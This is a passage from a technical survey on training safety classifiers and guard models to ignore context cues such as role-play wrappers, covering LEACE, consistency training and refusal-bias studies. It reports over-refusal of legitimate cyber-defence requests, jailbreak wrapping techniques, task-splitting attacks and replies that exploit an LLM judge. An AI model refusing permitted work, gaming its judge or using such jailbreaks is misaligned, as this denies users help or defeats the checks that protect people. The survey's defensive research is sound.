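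In the toy filter, the rule that uses only the role-play opening misclassifies 5% of requests in environment A and 15% in B. Requiring both cues gives error rates of 12.5% and 17.5%, and using only the content cue gives 20% in both. With the error rate as the loss, V-REx selects the role-play rule when β is below about 53, the rule requiring both cues when β is between 53 and 160, and the content rule when β is above 160. The developer has to choose β without data from the environment where the filter will be deployed.

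*Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) describes V-REx as also aiming at predictive invariance, and reports its creators' argument that it can handle covariate shifts on which IRM fails. But equal losses are only a proxy for predictive invariance. In Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example, the rule that uses the cause X₁ has a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, because the outcome is noisier in the second. The rule Y = X₂, which uses the effect, has an error of 1 in both. It is the only linear rule with equal errors, so with a large β V-REx would choose it and discard the cause. A safety dataset with careless annotators could cause the same problem, since even a perfect filter would appear to make more errors on it than on a carefully labelled one. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, consider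 V-REx's variance penalty theoretically unsupported and propose a slightly different one, with a rule for setting its weight.

*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss in the worst group of training examples, without trying to remove anything from the representation. If the groups are the environments, it keeps the toy filter's shortcut, because the shortcut's worst error rate is 15% and the content cue's is 20%. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, minimising the worst loss leads to the same kind of solution as minimising a weighted average of the losses. In their regression example, minimising any such average produces a model that puts at least 91% of its weight on X₂.

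The choice of groups can change the result. Suppose the developer can label role-play openings and splits the toy filter's data into four groups: harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the opening. The role-play rule gets every request wrong in two of the groups, while the content rule gets 20% wrong in each group. Group DRO would therefore choose the content rule. Ordinary training would too if the four groups were weighted equally, because the opening would no longer predict whether a request is harmful. The representation may still fully encode the opening, so the filter can start to use it again if someone retrains the final layer on data with the old imbalance.

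### Erasing a cue from a finished representation

Developers who monitor a model through its activations often cannot retrain the model, but they can transform the activations before a probe reads them. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced *iterative null-space projection* (INLP). It needs activations and a label for the cue, and it repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the cue from the activations.
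2. Project the activations onto the classifier's null space, the set of directions to which it does not respond. For a cue that is either present or absent, this removes one dimension.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when it can no longer predict the cue.

Many of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP for gender with a single projection that removes the direction between the two groups' means. After that one projection, linear classifiers could no longer predict gender. INLP took about 8 rounds to get the same result, and random projections did about as well as its remaining rounds.

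*LEACE* (2023) explains why and derives the least damaging edit of this kind. Its main theorem states that the average activation is the same for every value of a cue if and only if no linear predictor can use the activations to predict the cue with a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function. Convex losses include the ones in common use. Equal averages rule out a better linear predictor because, with a convex loss, the predictor's average loss over the examples with a given cue value is at least its loss at their average activation. If these averages are all equal, the predictor gives the same answer at each of them, and a constant predictor could give that answer too.

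The LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions in which the rescaled activations vary with the cue, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from x. In a test with 18 parts of speech as the concept, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from the activations of BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and the concept was still detectable.

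The toy filter shows what the guarantee covers. Code each cue as 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the developer supplies only environment labels, LEACE changes nothing, because each cue has an average of 0.5 in both A and B. If the developer labels the role-play opening itself, LEACE makes the opening's own coordinate constant and replaces the content cue by

content − 0.48 · (opening − 0.5)

| Opening | Content cue | Value after erasure | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
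|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.76 | 720 | 20 |
| present | absent | −0.24 | 180 | 80 |
| absent | present | 1.24 | 80 | 180 |
| absent | absent | 0.24 | 20 | 720 |

The average value is now 0.5 both with and without the opening, so the cue is linearly guarded. But the four values are all different, so a nonlinear classifier can identify exactly which requests have the opening from this value alone. Even the simple rule "the opening is present if the value is negative" is right for 63% of requests, because the guarantee covers convex losses and not accuracy.

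LEACE's guarantee therefore suits a simple linear probe better than a probe with hidden layers or a text guard. For a whole network, *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from the input to each layer in turn. It fits each eraser to activations already changed by the earlier ones. *LEACE* tests this on LLaMA and Pythia language models with up to 30 billion parameters. Scrubbing parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. The model clearly used the erased information, but parts of speech are a very broad concept, and *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower ones.

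The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | Labels needed besides harm | What it equalises across environments or cue values | Condition it aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | Environment; harm labels only for the source | Distribution of the representation | Marginal invariance |
| IRM | Environment | Best final classifier | Predictive invariance |
| V-REx | Environment | Average loss | Predictive invariance, indirectly |
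| INLP, LEACE | The cue; no harm labels | Average activation | Marginal independence from the cue, for linear readers |
| Group DRO | Environment or group | Nothing; minimises the worst loss | None |

### Whether the cues are really gone

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used Twitter messages to test whether an adversary's failure during training shows that the cue is gone. They trained networks to predict a message's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, and used a gradient reversal layer to try to remove the writer's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age from the representation. Half of the messages came from each demographic group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training, they froze the network and trained a new classifier to recover the attribute from the representation.

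In the experiment on sentiment and race, the training adversary was right 49.0% of the time, which looks like complete removal. The new reader had the same architecture and used the same data, but it was right 56.0% of the time. On 166,000 messages that had played no part in the adversarial training, readers reached 59.7%. The other pairs of tasks and attributes gave similar results:

| Main task | Attribute | Reader's accuracy without adversarial training | Reader's accuracy after it |
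|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information but never all of it, and it removed little about gender and age. This is probably because the encoder only has to defeat the adversary used in training, so the attribute can remain readable in some other way. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting because probes also recovered the attributes from messages used in the adversarial training. They also found rarer words in the messages from which probes consistently recovered the author's race, perhaps because rare words receive too few updates for adversarial training to remove the information. Context information from unusual prompt formats could remain in a safety classifier's representation for the same reason.

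Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier adversarial weights and several adversaries at once, but these helped only somewhat. Five adversaries lowered the reader's accuracy for race from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the network failed to learn its main task. They also linked race to sentiment in the training data so that race became a shortcut, which is closer to a safety classifier's situation. A reader then recovered race 73.5% of the time without adversarial training, about 61% with one adversary and about 59% with five.

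*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) reports a larger remaining leak. Probes recovered a protected attribute from the hidden layer 84.3% of the time after training with one adversary and 85.3% after training with several. INLP reduced this to 66.6%, but accuracy on the main task was about 6 points lower than with an adversary. Probes recovered the attribute from the classifier's final output only 61.5% of the time after training with one adversary. Premise 2 was therefore false of the representation, but the classifier's output depended on the attribute much less than the hidden-layer results suggest.

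Linear erasure can also leave context readable among requests with the same label, which a standard check can miss. In the toy filter, LEACE made the average value 0.5 both with and without the role-play opening. Among harmful requests alone, however, the average is 0.56 with the opening and 1.04 without it, so the opening is still linearly readable once the label is known. The erased value also ranks requests by harm less well than the original content cue did.

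He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the cue and the label are associated. Suppose an erasure makes the average representation the same with and without the cue within each class, m₁ for harmful requests and m₀ for harmless ones. If a share π₁ of requests with the cue are harmful and a share π₀ of those without it, the overall averages with and without the cue differ by

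(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if the cue is unrelated to harm or the representation has no linear signal of harm left. He and colleagues found the predicted leak in image embeddings. After LEACE, face attributes remained detectable within classes in all four vision models they tested. In chest X-rays with a collapsed lung as the label, the presence of a chest tube was still detectable within each diagnosis, even though a reader that used the whole erased dataset recovered it less well than the diagnosis alone would allow. Their variant of LEACE instead equalises the averages within each class. In the toy filter, it would remove the opening and leave the content cue untouched.

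The same distinction may explain a result in *LEACE*. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies reduced the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised the gap again to 0.158. LEACE guarantees equal average scores over all men and all women, but not within each profession, so a refitted linear classifier can still treat the two groups differently. He et al. add that this equality is guaranteed only on the data used to fit the eraser.

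Recent methods also try to prevent nonlinear probes from recovering the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects embeddings onto fewer dimensions so that their whole distribution, not just the average, is similar for each value of the concept. With some settings, probes did little better than guessing on the erased embeddings. The concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, but this also leaves less room for other information. *MANCE* (2026) can start from LEACE, match the covariances as well, and then remove whatever nonlinear probes still find. It measures leakage on held-out data and names an earlier method, Obliviator, as the state of the art.

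*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) argues that these earlier nonlinear methods lack guarantees, so they may only make a concept harder to recover instead of removing it. Its method trains an encoder to produce an erased version of a language model's representation, and a decoder to rebuild the original from the erased version and the concept's value. Training also penalises any statistical dependence between the erased version and the concept. If the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is exactly zero, the erased version keeps all the other information, and no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from it. In a test on predicting professions from BERT's representations, the method leaked less about gender than Obliviator at comparable accuracy.

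The proof does not show that training will reach these ideal conditions, and it assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything else in the representation. A shortcut violates this assumption because it is, by definition, correlated with harm in the training data. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when the concept is entangled with the rest of the representation, no method can erase it completely and preserve everything else. In their simulations, small departures from independence did only a little damage.

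## Training refusals and guard models to ignore wording

A classifier can encode the wording of a request and still classify every wording the same way. Several recent training methods leave the context cues in the representation and train the model so that the cues no longer change its decision. This is a weaker goal than removing the cues from the representation.

The goal is counterfactual invariance to wording, meaning that two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words should get the same verdict. Ordinary datasets seldom contain such pairs, so developers write the missing versions with templates or a language model. Under this goal, Premise 2 requires only that training remove the cues' influence on the verdict. A probe might still recover a role-play opening from the activations after training, as Elazar and Goldberg's probes recovered a writer's race, but this would no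 longer mean that the training had failed. Premise 1 depends on whether the developer's wordings resemble the ones users will send.

### Consistency training

A model often refuses a plain harmful request but answers the same request when it is wrapped in a role-play. In the Google DeepMind paper *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use the model's response to the plain, or "clean", prompt as the training target for the "wrapped" prompt.

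The output form is *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which other researchers had introduced to make models less likely to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The developer samples a response y from the current model to the clean prompt, pairs it with the wrapped prompt, and fine-tunes the model to minimise

−log π(y | wrapped prompt)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the response. If the developer's policy on refusals changes, the targets can be sampled again from the updated model, so nobody has to rewrite a stock of model answers.

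The activation form, *activation consistency training* (ACT), uses no responses. It minimises the average of

‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that the two prompts share. Here h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model, which stay fixed. If a role-play opening comes before the request, the shared tokens include the request itself. The activations at the opening's own tokens remain free, so even this form does not erase the opening.

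Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to ignore a user's wrong suggestions on multiple-choice questions, and found that the two forms work differently. ACT brought the activations for clean and wrapped prompts closer together but had little effect on the BCT loss. BCT made the model's answers more consistent while pushing those activations further apart, so a model can learn to treat two prompts the same way even as its representations of them become less similar.

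For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful instructions in role-plays, added prefixes and suffixes, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, between 830 and 1,330 depending on the model. The tests mixed familiar and new jailbreaks. Two further test sets, of 86 and 105 prompts, contained harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were as follows:

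| Training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Successful attacks, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which imitate the style of jailbreaks. This is probably because every training pair contains a harmful request, so the model learned to refuse when it saw the wrapper, much like the polite opening in Xue and colleagues' example. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts that look harmful would reduce these false refusals, but they left such data out to compare the methods in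 isolation. They also attribute part of the problem to how they chose among training runs, since milder BCT settings caused fewer false refusals.

The last row suggests that much of the benefit comes from simply including wrapped prompts in the training data. Fine-tuning on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous model, blocked somewhat fewer attacks than BCT but caused fewer false alarms.

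Consistency training copies the response to the clean prompt even when that response is wrong, so it can make a model consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by filtering the data. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that the method can also worsen a model's existing misalignment.

### Anchor Invariance Regularization

BCT needs a version of the request on which the model already behaves well. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a version that a simple rule can score reliably, such as a multiple-choice question about a harmful request. A free-form reply to a jailbreak usually needs another language model as judge, and training may produce unsafe replies that the judge scores highly.

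Wang and colleagues first show why V-REx's penalty on unequal losses does badly here. Let R_a be the risk (the expected reward with its sign reversed) in the reliable format, the "anchor", and R_o the risk in the open-ended format. With one format of each kind, the V-REx objective is

½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²

Suppose R_a = 0.1, R_o = 0.5 and λ = 5. The objective is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If training raises R_a to 0.3 and leaves R_o unchanged, the objective falls to 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, even though the model has become worse in one format and no better in the other. Slightly raising the anchor's risk R_a lowers the objective whenever λ exceeds 1/(R_o − R_a), which is 2.5 in this example. Wang and colleagues prove that some change to the model's parameters has this effect whenever λ is that large, the anchor has the lower risk, the gradient of the anchor's risk is not zero, and the gradients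 of the two risks are not parallel.

Their alternative, *Anchor Invariance Regularization* (AIR), uses the penalty

Σ (R_o − sg[R_a])²

summed over the open-ended formats. The stop-gradient operator sg leaves the value of R_a unchanged but treats it as a constant when the software computes derivatives. For one open-ended format, the gradient of the penalty is

2(R_o − R_a) ∇R_o

The penalty's gradient contains no ∇R_a, so the penalty does not directly push the anchor to get worse. In the example, it pushes R_o down from 0.5 towards 0.1. If the judge's scores make R_o lower than R_a, the penalty pushes R_o up instead. Wang and colleagues intend the downward push to discourage replies that exploit the judge, though it would also discourage open-ended replies that really are better. They add that the result concerns only the penalty. Both formats share the same parameters, so an update that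 improves open-ended replies can still affect the anchor.

The risk is an average over sampled responses, which one cannot differentiate directly. Wang and colleagues therefore add λ times the following term to the training loss:

−(1/N) Σᵢ (r̄_a − r̄_o) · rᵢ · log π(yᵢ | s)

Here rᵢ is the reward for response yᵢ to an open-ended prompt s, r̄_o is the mean reward on that prompt, and r̄_a is the mean reward on the anchors for the same case. The term raises the probability of responses with positive rewards while r̄_o is below r̄_a, and lowers it once r̄_o is higher. The rest of the loss comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

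Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight model, for 3,000 steps on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and school mathematics. In the safety part, they turned harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset into anchors with strict formats and into open-ended variants based on common jailbreak templates. A frozen copy of Qwen judged the open-ended replies during training, and GPT-4.1 judged them in the test. Group accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gets every variant right:

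| Training | Safety, in-distribution | Safety, out-of-distribution | Moral reasoning, out-of-distribution | Mathematics, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.4% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6% | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 12.71% in-distribution and 33.49% out-of-distribution, which are percentage-point differences between AIR and plain GRPO, averaged over the three domains. Against GSPO, a related training method, the out-of-distribution gain is about 25 points. V-REx halved group accuracy on the in-distribution safety cases but did little harm in mathematics, where a program can check most variants. One would expect this if the symmetric penalty lowers performance on reliable formats towards that on unreliable ones.

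Accuracy on single prompts doesn't show most of these differences. GPT-5.2 handled 85% of the out-of-distribution safety prompts correctly, but got every variant right in only 26% of cases. AIR also changed behaviour much more than representation. With AIR, the hidden states of a case's variants were on average only 17% closer to their common centre than with GRPO.

Wang and colleagues also tested AIR after replacing the judge with a rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". Models trained with and without AIR both earned nearly the full reward, but only the one trained with AIR also did well under a stricter judge, because the anchors supplied information that this reward lacked.

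The out-of-distribution variants came from different generating models and different procedures for writing prompts, so they do test unfamiliar wording. But Wang and colleagues fixed the variants in advance and did not search for wordings that make the trained model fail. Even without such a search, the model trained with GRPO and AIR got at least one variant wrong in 39% of the out-of-distribution safety cases, and an attacker who can retry needs only one success. The safety test also uses only harmful requests, so it cannot detect extra false alarms like those that BCT caused. Wang and colleagues found that a large λ lowered overall accuracy, perhaps because the model ignored legitimate differences between variants.

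### Guard models for several formats and policies

A guard model can fail on a familiar harm in an unfamiliar format, for instance when a data leak appears in the log of an agent's actions instead of a user's prompt. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations, logs of one agent and logs of several agents. They fine-tuned a small guard on all five formats with an additional contrastive loss. For an input i and another version p of the same case with the same label, the loss is

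−log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ) ]

where z is a normalised representation, τ is a constant and the sum runs over the other inputs in the batch. The loss falls as the two versions move closer together relative to the other inputs. The versions must share a label because a case can change from harmful to harmless between formats. A harmful prompt may have received a refusal, for example, and the guard must keep the two apart.

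Pham and colleagues tested the guard on three benchmarks with unfamiliar log formats or policies. They report F1, the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision, here averaged over the benchmarks:

| Guard model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Original guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the five formats | 55.7 |
| With the contrastive loss | 69.2 |
| With the contrastive loss and a loss that penalises overconfidence | 68.7 |

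Ordinary fine-tuning on more formats accounted for about 32 points of the 45-point gain, and pulling the versions together accounted for 13. Performance on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed. Pham and colleagues make no claim about entirely new kinds of harm, and they warn that their synthetic logs may be simpler than real ones.

The operator's policy is a context that a guard must not ignore. *DynaGuard* (2025), which presents a guard for user-defined policies, notes that an early guard trained on a fixed list of harms, LlamaGuard, adapts poorly to new categories outside toxicity. The training data for *AdaGuard* (2026) vary the policy and the interaction in three ways:

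- Structural changes reorder the rules, rename them or add rules that the interaction does not violate. The substance of the verdict stays the same.
- Policy counterfactuals change a permission, threshold or exception and keep the interaction fixed.
- Behavioural counterfactuals keep the policy and change a recorded fact, such as whether someone had authorisation or whether the agent refused or carried out a request.

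The guard's developers reassess each altered example and give it a new reference verdict where necessary. The 10,939 training examples, with policies of up to 100 rules, thus train the guard to ignore changes that leave the right verdict the same and respond to those that alter it. This also partly addresses concept shift, because a new policy may change the right verdict on a request but not the right verdict on a given request and policy together. Premise 4 can then hold for a guard that takes both as input.

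A guard model trained on varied policies can still fail on unfamiliar formats. In Pham and colleagues' comparison, PolicyGuard-4B, a model specialized for detecting policy violations, had an F1 of 88 on its own benchmark but 7 on unfamiliar agent logs.

### When the context is a claim of authorisation

*AdaGuard*'s examples record authorisation as a fact, but a chatbot often has only the user's claim to rely on. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, examined this problem using 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. All the requests were legitimate, because student teams in the competition defend live systems against professional attackers. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which all date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

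The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting deflections and answers too generic to be useful as refusals. Campbell's (2026) summary in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* describes them all as outright refusals. The figure is probably too high, because the pattern-matching program that counted refusals flagged 50% of a validation sample of 200 responses, while human raters flagged 35%.

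Requests with at least one of eleven attack terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The two groups may also differ in the tasks they contain, because Campbell and colleagues separated them with a word list, although they call the groups semantically equivalent. The published rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained an attack term and that these account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals, so the terms cannot explain most refusals.

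Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier given only attack terms and claims of authorisation had an AUC of 0.57, little better than guessing. One given embeddings, which summarise the meaning of the whole prompt as a list of numbers, had an AUC of 0.83. The models seem to refuse requests whose meaning is close to that of harmful ones. They refused 34% of requests for malware analysis and none for log analysis. Invariance to wording would not prevent these refusals, because a question about how malware survives a reboot is close in meaning to a request for malware that does so, however the user phrases it. Premise 3 is doubtful for such requests, since the text alone may not contain enough evidence to tell a defender from an attacker.

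Claims of authorisation increased refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that contained a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims but kept the technical task, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This comparison is more convincing than the vocabulary comparison because the tasks stay roughly the same. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both a claim and an attack term deserves less weight because, judging by the other rates, it is based on only about ten requests.

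Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks, which often include them. This association can be reasonable. If 30% of attackers and 6% of defenders claim authorisation, a claim multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by 5. But that factor depends on how models respond to the claim. If a model helped everyone who made it, both groups would learn to make it, and it would soon carry almost no information. An authorisation claim, which anyone can type, should therefore not get a user help that the model would otherwise refuse. It is also a poor reason to refuse a defender who would have received help without it.

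Actual authorisation should still count. Let a record whether the operator has verified the user's authorisation, and let x(c) be the request with the claim c. A sensible requirement is

f(x(c), a) = f(x(c′), a) for all claims c and c′

while f(x, verified) may differ from f(x, unverified). The classifier then ignores what the user types about authorisation but responds to the operator's record. Campbell recommends something similar, with authorisation as a separate system signal instead of text in the prompt. An operator could supply it through verified accounts, for example, though it would then have to protect those accounts from theft and misuse.

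Where no such record exists, the decision can rest on what the answer would enable. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighing a request's offensive risk against its defensive benefit instead of relying solely on the user's intent. Considering what the answer would enable also works for other kinds of context, such as fiction. A fictional setting matters if it turns a request for bomb-making instructions into a request for a scene without usable detail. If the story would have to contain the full instructions, the setting doesn't change the potential harm, and the classifier should ignore it.

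Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges that the framework still depends on experts to label each request by hand. The framework also evaluates each prompt in isolation, so an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. To catch this, a classifier needs the earlier conversation, so invariance training must not teach it to ignore that context.

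## Why invariance can fail without an adversary

Training a classifier to ignore context can fail even if nobody is trying to fool it. The training may damage the evidence of harm along with the context cues, which would make premise 3 false. Or the training environments may be too few or too similar to expose the cues that shift later, contrary to premise 1. Most of the relevant theorems come from research on fairness and image recognition, but they hold for any classifier that meets their assumptions.

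### Perfect alignment with reversed labels

In the simplest failure, the input is a single number x. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses a source domain in which x is uniform between −1 and 0 and a target domain in which x is uniform between 1 and 2. If we call one of the two labels "harmful", source inputs are harmful when x is above −1/2, and target inputs are harmful when x is below 3/2. The rule "flag x if it lies between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors in either domain.

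Suppose an encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than guessing. But the harmful inputs are now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. The harmful source input −0.25 and the harmless target input 1.75 both become 0.75, so any label for 0.75 is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same is true of every other value. The two error rates therefore sum to 1 for every classifier, and a classifier that is perfect in the source is wrong about every input in the target.

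An encoder that replaced each target input x by 2 − x would have worked. The target would again be uniform between 0 and 1, but the harmful inputs would be in the upper half of both domains. DANN's training objective contains only the label loss on the source and the domain loss, so it has the same value for both encoders, and telling them apart requires labels from the target.

This doesn't contradict the bound behind DANN, because the encoder also changes β, the lowest total error that one classifier can reach on the two domains. β is 0 for the raw inputs and 1 for the badly encoded ones, so the bound then allows any target error. A developer without target labels would not notice, since the source error and the distance between the domains are both 0.

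Within each domain, the encoded number still determines the label, so premise 3 holds for each domain separately. It fails if we require one classifier to work in both. We could also say that training makes premise 4 fail, since one rule worked in both domains before the encoder changed the inputs.

### When the share of harm differs

Half of the inputs in each domain of that example are harmful. If the share of harm differs between domains, marginal invariance causes errors whichever encoder the developer chooses. Zhao and colleagues prove that

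source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label distributions of the two domains, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. d_Z is the same distance for the representations. The bound assumes that the classifier computes its verdict from Z alone, that the input determines the label, and that d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended the result to more than two classes and to labels that the input does not fully determine. The bound can be far below the actual error, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is 0 in their own example, where the errors sum to 1.

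A simpler bound gives a higher figure for safety data. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) studies fairness, with demographic groups in place of environments. It proves that if a classifier flags the same share of both groups, its error rates on the two groups sum to at least the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels.

Suppose that a developer has a benchmark in which 50% of the requests are harmful and a sample of traffic in which 1% are, and that Z has the same distribution in both. Any classifier that reads only Z then flags the same share q of each. If it flags a share q of the benchmark, it must be wrong about at least |0.5 − q| of the requests, since without errors it would flag exactly half. In the same way, it must be wrong about at least |q − 0.01| of the traffic. Whatever q is, the sum is at least

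|0.5 − q| + |q − 0.01| ≥ 0.49

The Jensen–Shannon bound gives only about 0.14 in this case.

How the errors divide depends on q. A developer who uses the benchmark as DANN's source would train the filter to be accurate there. If the filter becomes perfect on the benchmark, it also flags half of the traffic, and at least 49 of every 100 users get a false alarm. A filter that is perfect on the traffic flags only 1% of the benchmark, so it misses at least 98% of the harmful requests there. Average error can hide these misses, because if traffic makes up 95% of the pooled data, this second filter can be wrong on as little as about 2.5% of it.

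In the extreme case, one dataset is a collection of jailbreaks, all harmful, and the other is a sample of ordinary chat, all harmless, so no method can separate harm from its source with these data alone. Marginal invariance makes the catch rate equal the false-alarm rate, so the error rates sum to 1 and the filter is useless. The other two invariance conditions don't help either. Every representation satisfies class-conditional invariance, because each class comes from only one dataset. Predictive invariance rules out any value of Z that occurs in both datasets, so a representation that encodes only each dataset's formatting would pass.

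Partial alignment lowers the bound. Zhao and Gordon's more general version subtracts from the bound the total variation distance between the two distributions of Z, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of values. If the best possible domain classifier is right 60% of the time on equal numbers of requests from the benchmark and the traffic, this distance is 0.2, and the errors sum to at least 0.29. The bound reaches 0 when a domain classifier can be right 74.5% of the time, as expected, because the verdicts of a perfect harm classifier are enough to identify the dataset that often.

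Too much alignment reduced accuracy in experiments. Zhao and colleagues used DANN to transfer digit classifiers between three image datasets with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then fell gradually, while source accuracy kept rising. Tachet des Combes and colleagues saw a similar decline and found that DANN was merging classes common in the target with classes rare there. A developer who monitors only accuracy on labelled source data would miss the decline.

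### When harm and context overlap

Removing context can also weaken a classifier when the share of harm is equal everywhere. Suppose that a linear probe reads activations in which harmful and harmless requests differ, on average, by 2 standard deviations along a direction h, with equal noise in all directions. A context cue moves the activations along another direction c. If the cosine of the angle between h and c is 0.6, then projecting out c, as one round of INLP would do with an ideal probe, leaves a share

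√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8

of the harm signal. The separation falls from 2 to 1.6 standard deviations. With normally distributed noise, the AUC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it falls from 0.92 to 0.87. The loss is larger at a strict threshold:

| Cosine between harm and context | Separation after projection | AUC | Catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
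| 0 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 1.91 | 0.91 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 7% |

A small overlap costs almost nothing, since the remaining share depends on the square of the cosine.

The projection may still be worth the lower catch rate if the context shifts. With a cosine of 0.6, a shift of 2 standard deviations along c moves the original probe's scores by 1.2 standard deviations. If the threshold stays the same, a rise in scores increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to 13%, and a fall reduces the catch rate from 37% to 6%. The projected probe's false-alarm rate stays at 1% and its catch rate at 23% in either case.

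The assumption of equal noise also matters. If the context varies enough in training that the noise along c has a standard deviation of 3, that direction carries little information about harm. The best probe then has a separation of 1.65, and projecting out c only lowers it to 1.6. Removing c therefore lowers separation most when the context is a steady, informative cue in training, which is also when ordinary training relies on it most.

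### Removing the wrong direction

In the projection example, the developer knows c, but in practice developers have to estimate it from examples. If the cue is associated with harm in those examples, the estimated direction contains some of the evidence of harm, and removing it damages that evidence. This is why LEACE mixed the role-play opening into the toy filter's content cue. A classifier that had used only the content cue would then treat the opening as evidence of innocence.

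Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that even under ideal conditions, a better probe often won't find the pure context direction. They assume that the representation keeps the task's features and the concept's features in separate coordinates, and that a linear rule can predict the concept perfectly from its own features. They consider a probe trained to maximise its margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest examples. If the task's features also separate the concept's two values among those nearest examples, the probe gives them some weight because this widens the margin, even though it doesn't improve accuracy.

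Projecting out such a probe's direction mixes the two kinds of features, and later projections can't undo the mixing. Each further round with a new direction shrinks the representation, so enough rounds can destroy everything in it. Adversarial training has a related problem under similar assumptions, because there is an encoder that depends on the concept but on which the adversary does no better than on a clean encoder. This encoder also gives the main classifier a wider margin than the clean one does, so training can prefer it.

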